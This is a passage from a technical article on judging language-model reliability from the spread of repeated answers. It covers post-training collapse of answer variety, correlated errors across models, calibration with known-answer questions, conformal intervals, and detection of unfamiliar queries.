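4. If one of the two remaining candidates is significantly more frequent, knowledge is consistent. If not, it is conflicting.

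They applied the tests to nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, using two medical and two general question sets, all with three answer options. Consistent knowledge, right or wrong, was more common than conflicting knowledge. When a model was split between two answers, one of them was usually right. Larger models within a family had consistent correct knowledge on more questions.

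In the last test, a split of about 60 to 40 is enough for the label "consistent", so a consistently wrong model may still give the right answer in 40 of 100 replies. The tests also treat any clear departure from an even spread as knowledge. Kang and colleagues' model, which fell back on B or C whenever a question was unfamiliar, would count as having conflicting knowledge of questions it knew nothing about. If it had fallen back on B alone, the class would be consistent correct or consistent wrong, depending on whether B happened to be the right answer. A consistent error may therefore come from a falsehood the model learned or from a default answer it gives when it has no knowledge of the question.

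### How post-training narrows answers

Training on a score favours giving the most likely answer every time, so post-training can make repeated answers agree without adding any facts. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, a base model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. The more frequent answer is right on 60 of the questions, and the other is right on the remaining 40. One random reply per question is then right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time on average, while always giving the more frequent answer is right 60% of the time.

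Always giving the most probable answer raises accuracy to 60%. Ten samples per question from the base model would usually have included different answers, but now all ten agree, even on the 40 questions that the model gets wrong.

In practice, post-training can also make a model more accurate or teach it to abstain, so a narrower spread of answers sometimes reflects an improvement. Training methods other than reinforcement learning can also narrow the spread. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that ordinary fine-tuning on example responses reduces the variety of a model's output.

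### Showing uncertainty and drawing at random

A model could be good at reflecting what it learned but bad at producing random numbers on request, and these two abilities are easy to confuse. If a user asks for a town's population fifty times, the model only has to supply probabilities that reflect what it learned, and the software draws the answers. If the user asks for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the software draws in the same way, but the model's probabilities have to match a target set by the prompt.

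Jang, Kim and Lee, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the second ability with the total variation distance between the target *P* and the observed shares *Q*:

$$TV(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |P_k - Q_k|$$

The distance is 0 when the two distributions match perfectly and 1 when they have no answer in common. If a model should answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time but always answers A, the distance is 0.3.

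In one experiment, GPT-4o was called 200 times for each of five target distributions, such as a fair coin and an even choice among the numbers 1 to 5. The average distance between its answers and the targets was 0.52. Always giving one of the most likely answers would produce a distance of 0.54, so its answers had collapsed almost completely. Explaining the problem to the model, showing it examples and having it work through a sampling algorithm step by step all left the distance at 0.43 or more. The algorithm failed because it needed a random number, which the model had to supply. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

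A higher temperature wouldn't fix this. On some targets, the logits of the top two answers differed by 14 or more. A 70/30 split needs a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the temperature would have to be near 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

When asked to describe the distribution in a single call, the same model missed by only 0.03, but the prompt had stated the target, so the model could largely repeat it. A test on 100 questions from American opinion surveys was harder because the model had to estimate how the public had answered. The model's description of the distribution missed the survey results by 0.22, while the pooled answers of 100 simulated respondents missed by 0.46. In a separate check, the same simulated person was asked the same question 50 times, and in 57% of cases every answer was identical.

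Jang, Kim and Lee also compared smaller open models before and after instruction tuning, again on five targets:

| Model | Distance, base model | Distance, instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models weren't reliable either, and all three failed on both uneven five-way targets. For OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage of training, the distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after fine-tuning on example responses, 0.411 after training on preferences between responses, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

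Further training did not by itself make sampling worse. A version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further pretraining, largely on code, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model. The researchers also added varying amounts of the weight change from tuning to a base model. Sampling got worse as they added more, and at 125% of the change it was worse than in the released tuned model.

UnpredictaBench tests sampling on request much more widely. Its 448 problems include named distributions, short computer programs with random output, lists to shuffle, and everyday situations. One example describes six components with different chances of failure and asks for a possible number of failures in one inspection. Abaskohi and colleagues put each problem to a model 100 times in separate calls and compared the results with 10,000 draws from the true distribution, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov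 test. This test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{model}}(x) - F_{\text{true}}(x)|$$

A model passes a problem unless the test's p-value is below 0.0001. With 100 samples, that allows a gap of up to about 0.22, so a model asked to flip a fair coin could return 72 heads and still pass. Even by this lenient standard, no model passed more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%, while Qwen 3.5 2B, a much smaller model, passed 17.7%. These scores are for models answering without reasoning. Reasoning first helped somewhat but didn't eliminate the failures.

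Both sets of results are consistent with repeated samples carrying some information about a model's uncertainty on factual questions. Semantic entropy detected errors fairly well in the six instruction-tuned models that Farquhar and colleagues tested, even though the prompts did not ask for random answers. A model can fail to simulate a fair coin and still give more varied answers about a birthday it doesn't know than about the capital of France.

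The results give reason for caution, because post-training may narrow the spread of factual answers as it narrows that of requested draws. They also rule out some shortcuts. Telling a model to vary its answers in proportion to its confidence requires it to sample on request, which these models fail to do. A narrow spread of answers about a chance event, such as the next roll of a die, is not evidence of its outcome. And a model that accurately describes a distribution stated in its prompt, or even public opinion, may not be able to describe its own uncertainty, as the poor results for stated confidence suggest.

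### Widening the answers again

Further training can restore some of the lost variety. Abaskohi and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues, who did this by fine-tuning models on their own outputs, sampled at a shifted temperature. Abaskohi and colleagues also cite a study in which fine-tuning brought simulated survey answers closer to real opinion, though the answers remained less varied than people's.

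Variety alone doesn't make a model's sampling more accurate. A model that should answer A 70% of the time and B 30% gains no accuracy by learning to divide its answers equally among A, B, C and D. Better-matched sampling also makes a single reply less accurate. In the example of 100 questions, restoring the 60/40 split would lower the accuracy of one random reply from 60% to 52%. The user could recover most of the loss by drawing several replies and taking the most frequent, but would have to pay for the extra draws.

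Sampling on request is easier when the randomness comes from outside the model. A program can draw a number between 0 and 1, and the model can follow a rule such as "answer A if the number is below 0.7". Abaskohi and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can turn supplied random seeds into draws from a target distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee instead varied the wording of survey questions and the order of the options from call to call, which cut the error of their simulated respondents by 21% at no extra cost. This method is less suitable for studying uncertainty because the changes in wording themselves add spread.

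### Evidence from outside the samples

Since repeated errors come from the model itself, detecting them requires information that its samples don't contain. A second model is the most convenient source, but it may make some of the same errors. In the made-up example, ten agreeing samples are right with probability 6/7 (86%), or odds of 6 to 1. Suppose a second model agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement then raises the odds to 6 × 0.9/0.5 = 10.8 to 1, a probability of 92%. Disagreement is more informative, since it lowers the probability from 86% to 55%. If the second model agreed only 10% of the time when the first is wrong, agreement would raise the probability to 98%.

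Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models erred on the same MATH problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Pooling samples from all five models, for 125 votes per question, gave no reliable improvement on the four question sets that had no automatic check.

Bradley compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of more than 12,000 questions, most with many options. For each pair of models, he counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. Every pair agreed more often than random choice among the wrong options would predict, by a median of 13 standard deviations. The typical pair had about 4,600 shared errors, so even a small excess would be many standard deviations above chance. If every question had ten options, 13 standard deviations would mean agreeing on about 17% of the shared errors, compared with 11%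 by chance. Some of the excess is unsurprising, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

Agreement sometimes reveals that the answer key is wrong. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong option. In six of them, the key was mistaken or more than one option was right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap substantially more between models from the same developer or built on the same base model. They also overlap more between models that are individually accurate. A second model is therefore a better check if it comes from a different developer, but it may become less useful as models improve.

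Models can agree on answers even when no answer is correct. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D after each. Some pairs of models reached 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A shared tendency, such as choosing B after a string that contains a capital B, could produce this agreement.

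Outside sources can supply information that the models lack. When Xiao and colleagues gave their nine models passages that supported the right answer, the share of consistent correct knowledge rose on all four sets of questions. Far fewer questions became consistent correct when the passages came from a less selective search, which may not find such evidence. When the passages lacked the evidence, the models either refused or settled on a wrong answer. Ten samples that rely on the same misleading web page will agree as closely as ten that rely on a good one, so it is better to count independent sources than samples.

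Consistent errors were also harder to correct. Shortening the passages while keeping their content helped in every class except "consistent wrong". Naming the journal or Wikipedia article and telling the model to trust it over its memory worked better than shortening on consistent errors. Combining the two methods raised the rate of successful corrections by an average of 4.3 percentage points across the five classes.

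Repeated samples are much more useful when a program can check the answers, as with computer code and some mathematics, because the user needs only one correct answer among the samples and doesn't have to trust the most frequent one. If every sample contains the same mistake, the program can reject them all but can't supply the correct answer.

For ordinary facts, a user can ask related questions whose answers must be consistent. A model that names Canberra as the capital of the state of Victoria may still answer "Australia" when asked what Canberra is the capital of. Numbers allow stricter checks. Even if all fifty samples for each question agree that a town has 12,400 inhabitants, an area of 6.2 square kilometres and a density of 3,100 people per square kilometre, at least one of these figures is wrong, because the first two imply a density of 2,000. Izzard and colleagues used this kind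 of check when they required the parts of each nutrient to add up to the whole.

Asking the related questions in separate sessions is best, because a model that has its earlier answers in context may simply calculate a density that fits them. For multiple-choice questions, Bradley's experiment suggests also checking whether the model picks the same option when the question is removed. If it does, its choice may have little to do with the question, though the option that looks most plausible without the question can also be correct. Consistency checks also miss errors that agree with each other. If the model has confused the town with a larger one of the same name, the population, area and density it gives may agree perfectly but all describe the wrong town.

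## Calibrating spread against questions with known answers

Testing a model on questions with known answers shows how often its most common answer is right when that answer makes up a given share of the samples. The same questions, together with some invented ones, can also help us choose a threshold for separating out-of-distribution queries from poorly known ones.

Turning spread into a probability of being right requires questions with known answers. Choosing a spread threshold to separate questions that have a right answer from those that don't, such as the population of an invented town, requires examples of both kinds. These tasks are separate because a low probability of being right doesn't show that a question has no right answer, and the probability is undefined when there is none.

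### Collecting the questions

1. Collect at least a few hundred questions with known answers, in the same format as the target questions. For populations, these should range from capital cities to villages that few web pages mention.
2. Add control questions whose answers the model cannot have learned, some about invented entities and others about events after its training data end.
3. Sample every question with the same prompt, settings, number of draws and method of merging answers as the target questions.
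4. Set aside a random third of the questions. Use the rest to choose the threshold and to fit a map from spread to accuracy (or, for numbers, to the size of the error).
5. Test the map and the threshold on the questions set aside.

The number of draws has to match because small samples inflate the top answer's share. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the top answer's share averages 0.69 in five draws and 0.56 in fifty.

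A map fitted on bare questions may also be wrong for questions asked in a chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and calibration error by 13.1%, and putting the questions in the chat format that public chatbots use added another 2.74% to the error.

A set of mostly easy questions is a poor basis for calibration. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that small random samples from easy arithmetic sets consist largely of confident right answers, which makes overconfidence hard to estimate. It suggests giving more weight to questions the model gets wrong. But it is safer to add hard questions chosen by some other sign of difficulty, such as how rarely web pages mention the subject. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026)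 warns that filtering calibration data by whether the model was right invalidates statistical guarantees. Such filtering also distorts the map. If 124 of 200 answers are right and we discard half of the right ones, the measured accuracy falls from 62% to 45%.

The invented entities should be as plausible as the real ones. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), which tests how well models find facts in a collection of documents, names its non-existent entities from the unused part of the list that supplied the real names. Any specific answer about them is a fabrication. The paper also includes questions about details that real documents lack, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. We could test a model's memory in the same way by asking when the tramway opened in a real village that never had one.

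Questions about events after the training cutoff need a separate group. They have right answers, and a model can sometimes guess the answers from earlier events, as with the winner of a football tournament.

### From a share to a probability

Suppose that 200 of the known-answer questions have top-answer shares near 0.70, and that the top answer is right for 124 of them, or 62%. The standard error of that accuracy is

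$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{200}} \approx 0.034$$

For a new question of the same kind with a share near 0.70, we should report a probability of 0.62 that the answer is right, with a standard error of 0.034. The 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.69, so the model is probably overconfident at this level. Drawing more replies to the new question would let us measure its share more precisely, but only more questions with known answers would narrow this interval.

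Repeating the calculation at other levels gives the points of a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate perfect calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The table gives made-up results for 1,000 questions, including the 200 above.

| Top-answer share | Questions | Right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 150 | 24% | 0.06 |
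| 0.50 | 150 | 42% | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 62% | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 300 | 91% | 0.09 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions *n_b* in each of the bins *b*:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

The average gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.084 here. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that this measure can be substantially biased and depends on the choice of bins. Bins with few questions inflate it, because accuracy in them differs from confidence by chance. Even with perfect calibration, a bin of 20 questions with shares of 0.70 would show an average gap of about 0.08.

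A low calibration error also doesn't make a score useful. If we gave every question in the table a confidence of 0.656, the overall accuracy, the calibration error would be zero, but the score could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, point out that calibration error can also look deceptively good when a model's confidence scores collapse into a narrow range that happens to be near its average accuracy.

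The Brier score guards against this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A constant confidence of 0.656 scores 0.226, the raw shares score 0.175, and calibrating the shares by replacing each with the accuracy at that level in the table gives 0.168. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones is 0.5 for the constant and 0.79 for the raw shares. Calibration leaves it at 0.79 because the order of the questions stays the same.

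In real results, unlike in the table, accuracy may dip by chance as the share rises. Isotonic regression removes these dips by fitting the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. Wherever accuracy falls, it merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their joint average. For example, if accuracy is 58% for 50 questions with shares near 0.60 and 52% for 50 questions with shares near 0.65, both groups get 55%. With only a hundred or so questions, the steps follow chance variation too closely, and Platt scaling, which fits a smooth logistic curve with two parameters, is safer.

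### Are sampled answers calibrated already?

A map from top-answer share to accuracy would be unnecessary if the two already matched. Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether they do in November 2025, using four families of openly available models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 replies to each question at temperature 1, merged those with the same meaning, took the top answer's share as the confidence, and checked whether that answer was right.

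The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (difficult factual questions). Each prompt included five worked examples and called for a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. The combinations of model, reply style and question set gave more than 650 evaluations.

| Model | Style of reply | Result |
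| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Short answer or sentence | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Step by step | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Short answer or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained | Step by step | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated even with a billion parameters or fewer, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. Taking the most frequent answer makes step-by-step replies underconfident. On GSM8K, different chains of reasoning often reached different answers, but the most frequent answer was almost always right. If that answer makes up 55% of the samples but is right 98% of the time, its share greatly understates its reliability.

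Nakkiran and colleagues explain the good calibration of base models with an argument similar to the one behind Kalai and colleagues' check on pretraining. Suppose a model's top answer has a share of 0.70 on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its training loss by multiplying the probability of every wording of the top answer by the same factor and rescaling:

$$\tilde p(y \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(y \mid x)\,e^{\tau} & \text{if } y \text{ expresses the top answer} \\ p(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

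With τ = −0.44, the share falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the average loss falls by

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats per question}$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment chosen for each level of confidence can lower its loss. An easy adjustment would therefore lower a miscalibrated model's loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

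The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token, because it has to start shifting probability there. This is plausible for a question like the capital of France, but much less so for a long calculation, where the answer depends on steps the model has not yet written. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect good calibration in step-by-step mathematics. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or training on preferences, since neither uses the pretraining loss.

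Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, the base version of Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned on example responses, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences. In the second, the researchers gave five sizes of Qwen2.5 a small amount of extra training to predict the distribution of their own answers to a GSM8K question from the question alone. The models and styles of reply for which this prediction worked well also had low calibration error. The researchers acknowledge that parts of the argument remain unproved, and they would not expect it to hold for the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

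An earlier test found better calibration in a model that reasons. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, and reported the results of asking OpenAI models each question 100 times at a temperature of 1. Accuracy rose with the frequency of the top answer for every model, and accuracy roughly equalled frequency for o1-preview, which reasons before answering. This is consistent with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which doesn't rule out calibration in such models but gives no reason to expect it. The SimpleQA test grouped answers by string matching, which may have understated some frequencies.

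SimpleQA is also an awkward set for calibrating the models used to build it. Its writers kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong, so those models look less reliable on it than they would on an ordinary mix of questions. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the reference answers are faulty, so even a perfect model might score only about 97%.

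Müller and colleagues likewise report good calibration for post-trained models that reason at length. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven sets of mostly scientific questions, with ten replies to each prompt. Agreement among the final answers was well calibrated, but token probabilities often were not, because many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option. The confidence that models stated in words was limited to a few high values and, for instruction-tuned models, showed no relation to accuracy.

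Their result conflicts less with that of Nakkiran and colleagues than it seems to. On multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately as right or wrong, so confidence was agreement on a yes-or-no judgement, not the share of a top answer among many. One of their main summaries is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect for a model whose shares were always 0.10 too high, even though its calibration error would be 0.10. It seems safest to expect sampled agreement to rank answers usefully, but to check the probabilities themselves for each model and type of question.

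### Intervals for numbers

For numerical answers, the natural test is coverage, the fraction of questions whose true value lies inside an interval computed from the model's samples for that question. If each interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the samples, it should contain the true value for about 90 of 100 questions.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to state their own intervals for estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as powers of ten. The models' 99% intervals contained the true answer only about 65% of the time.

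For GPT-4o mini, they also built intervals from the token probabilities of the possible answers, which are the probabilities that repeated sampling would estimate:

| Target coverage | Interval the model stated | Interval from token probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The model's stated 99% intervals contained the true value no more often than its stated 90% intervals. Its distribution of answers was a much better guide, though still somewhat too narrow.

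In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and Andreas asked models for whole distributions instead of ranges. The models estimated 178 averages and similar statistics from data on jobs, company finance and health. Many were for narrow groups, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The researchers chose the groups at random, so a model was unlikely to have read the answer.

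The estimates were roughly as accurate as those made from five observations from the data. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than a five-observation estimate for 37% of the job statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 74% of the health statistics. Combining its distribution with five real observations usually gave a better estimate than the observations alone.

The models' stated uncertainty was an unreliable guide to their error. It tended to rise with the error for health statistics, but not consistently for jobs or finance. In a normal distribution, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. For jobs and health, only a little over 80% of the true values fell within that range of the best models' stated distributions. For finance, reaching that share took three standard deviations. Changing the temperature, the level of reasoning or the form of the request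 made little difference.

Renda and colleagues did not compare the stated distributions with the spread of repeated estimates. The figures for GPT-4o mini suggest the spread may be better, but they come from one small model and one type of question. Both kinds of range need checking against known answers.

Conformal prediction can correct either kind. Epstein and colleagues take a set of *n* calibration questions with true values *yᵢ* and initial intervals from *Lᵢ* to *Uᵢ*, and compute how far each true value lies outside its interval:

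$$s_i = \max(L_i - y_i,\; y_i - U_i)$$

The score is negative when the true value is inside the interval. To reach a coverage of 1 − α, the method sorts the scores, takes the one at position *k* = ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and widens every new interval by that score, *q*, on both sides.

For town populations, logarithms work better. Suppose we have 99 towns with known populations and want 90% coverage, so *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.15 in base-10 logarithms, each end of an interval moves outward by a factor of 10^0.15, or about 1.41. A range of 7,000 to 10,000 becomes about 5,000 to 14,000.

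The guarantee requires the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions. *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines data as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same however we reorder them. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 scores, so it is no larger than *q* with probability at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but if the model's initial intervals are poor, the corrected ones are wide.

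The correction brought coverage close to the target for all the models that Epstein and colleagues tested. They also scored intervals by their width plus a penalty for missing the true value, so lower scores are better and very wide intervals score poorly. At the 99% level, GPT-4o mini's stated intervals scored 238, those from token probabilities scored 191, and the corrected ones scored 109.

This coverage is an average over questions. A 90% guarantee could mean 98% coverage for well-known towns and 82% for obscure ones if each group made up half the questions. Calibrating each group separately, as *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* describes for classes, gives each its own guarantee but requires enough questions in every group.

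Epstein and colleagues also suggest asking a model for its range many times, then taking the 5th percentile of the stated lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends instead of averaging them. They hypothesise that each range is too narrow because it is based on only a random slice of the model's distribution. If so, taking these percentiles corrects the width. Suppose each slice holds a fraction β of the probability and starts at a random point *I* between 0 and 1 − β. The lower end of a 90% range is then at the quantile *I* + 0.05β. The 5th percentile of *I* is 0.05(1 − β), and adding 0.05β gives exactly 0.05. This proof depends on the hypothesis about slices, so the resulting ranges also need to be tested on questions with known answers.

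### A threshold for unfamiliar questions

To separate out-of-distribution queries from poorly known ones, we need a score that tends to be higher for the first group. Spread is one candidate, but closeness to the default distribution is probably better.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be of little practical use. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained detectors on models' internal activations to find invented names in long replies. Their AUROC was near or above 0.9 in several settings, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine names, they caught only about 70% of the invented ones in long texts.

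How far we can trust an alarm also depends on how common out-of-distribution queries are. Suppose they make up 5% of queries, and a detector catches 90% of them with 10% false alarms. Out of 1,000 queries:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Out-of-distribution | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, are correct. With the same detector, 90% of alarms would be correct on a test set with equal numbers of each kind of query, so such a test greatly overstates how reliable the alarms are here. For 90% of alarms to be correct when only 5% of queries are out-of-distribution, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%. The detector is more useful for identifying in-distribution queries, since only 5 of the 860 queries it does not flag are out-of-distribution.

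Conformal methods provide a way to set the threshold without any examples of unfamiliar questions. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, ordinary data alone are enough to guarantee a limit on false alarms. We score *n* ordinary questions, here real ones on which the model has at least some knowledge, and compare the new query's score *s* with theirs:

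$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}$$

If 9 of 199 ordinary questions score at least as high as the new one, *p* is 10/200, or 0.05. Flagging every query with *p* at or below 0.05 raises a false alarm for at most 5% of ordinary queries on average. The smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 0.5% needs at least 199 ordinary questions. The invented entities are used to measure how many unfamiliar queries the detector catches, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

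With many queries, we may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the expected proportion of alarms that are false. In the example, it was about 68%. All the *p* values depend on the same calibration questions, so an unlucky set affects them all. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, proved that we can still control the false discovery rate under this dependence, on average over calibration sets.

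It is hard to choose ordinary questions for a language model because some obscure real towns may be missing from its training data, and we usually cannot check which. If the detector flags a question about one of these towns, we count a false alarm even though the flag was correct. Invented names may also be easier to detect than real things the model never read about, so the measured catch rate may be too high.

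Spread also detects some kinds of error better than others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* compared right answers with two kinds of error, using five samples at a temperature of 0.7. Consistency had an AUROC of about 0.84 for errors that did not draw on anything the model associated with the subject, but only about 0.62 for errors built on real associations. At the middle threshold, the method caught 87% of the first kind with 7.5% false alarms, and 60% of the second kind with 32% false alarms. The second kind is harder to detect because the model tends to repeat those errors.

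A user can also test the model's familiarity with a topic before reading the spread. The user first turns off web search and asks an easy, checkable question about the topic. If the model declines to answer, the user disregards the consistency of its other answers on that topic. If it does answer, the user turns search on, asks the real question several times in separate sessions, and treats variation as a sign of error.

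A small, informal trial of this procedure in 2026 gave promising results. Four models were asked for the total playing time of a season in each of eight sports leagues, five times in each of two runs. The easy question was the winning score in the league's final game. Variation explained 94% of the differences in average accuracy over all 64 sets of five answers, and 99.5% over the 52 sets left after dropping topics where a model had declined the easy question.

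These figures probably overstate how well the method would work elsewhere. The later test runs used the same eight leagues and the same question. Most answers were also nearly right, so a single bad answer lowered both the average accuracy and the consistency, making the two correlate almost automatically. The first step fails for a model that always guesses, as Gemini 3 Flash did in the trial, even about games played after its training data ended.

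### When a calibration does not carry over

A calibration map describes a model with particular settings and a particular mixture of questions. Changing only the settings can make the map inaccurate. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) built sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, aiming for 90% of the sets to include the right answer. When the settings were the same in calibration and use, an average of 90.2% did so across eight small models. When calibration used a different temperature or numerical precision, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%. A right answer that passes the threshold for inclusion at the calibration temperature may fail it at a lower temperature.

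Calibration also depends on the form of the text. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), writing the inputs in capitals cut a model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A recalibration map fitted on ordinary text reduced the error to 0.169, and one fitted on text in capitals reduced it to 0.116, so the old map was worth keeping until a new one was available.

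A map fitted on one set of questions can worsen calibration on another. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that maps fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on a harder set of arithmetic problems, but maps fitted on the harder set generally worsened calibration on GSM8K. Moving a map from one model to another could also severely worsen calibration. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a method that kept its calibration error at 0.08 when the language of the questions changed, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. But another version of the method, which performed well on familiar data, did worse than raw probabilities when the type of mathematics changed.

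Even questions from one subject may not be exchangeable. *SConU* (2025) found that conformal methods failed to achieve their guaranteed coverage within single domains, and noted that exchangeability is hard to verify in question answering.

If the calibration and target sets differ only in their mix of questions, reweighting can correct the map. Suppose that half of the 200 questions with shares near 0.70 concern famous subjects and have 74% accuracy, while the other half concern obscure subjects and have 50% accuracy, which gives the 62% average we reported. If 90% of the target questions with such shares concern obscure subjects, the corrected accuracy is 0.1 × 74% + 0.9 × 50%, or about 52%. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, this correction requires that accuracy within each group be the same in both sets and that the calibration set cover every kind of question in the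 target set.

Out-of-distribution queries fail the second condition almost by definition. Reweighting real towns cannot produce a town that the model never read about, and adding invented towns doesn't help because they have no true values. The 90% guarantee therefore does not apply to a conformal interval for Tavelmoor's population. This is why unfamiliar queries should be screened out before the map is applied, although some will get through.

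Questions with known answers may also be unusual because somebody wrote the answers down. Public question sets and their answers often end up in training data, and a model that memorised an answer will usually give it every time. In the table of 1,000 questions, 273 of the 300 with a share of 1.00 were right, or 91%. If the model had memorised 100 of those right answers, its accuracy on the other 200 questions would be 173/200, or 86.5%. The lower figure is the relevant one for a target question that no public set contains.

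Private records and newly computed statistics, such as those of Renda and colleagues, reduce this problem. The most direct check is to look up the correct answers to a random sample of the target questions. If the map predicts that 62% of the model's answers are right but only 20 out of 50 are, the shortfall is more than three standard errors, and the map needs refitting on questions more like the target questions.
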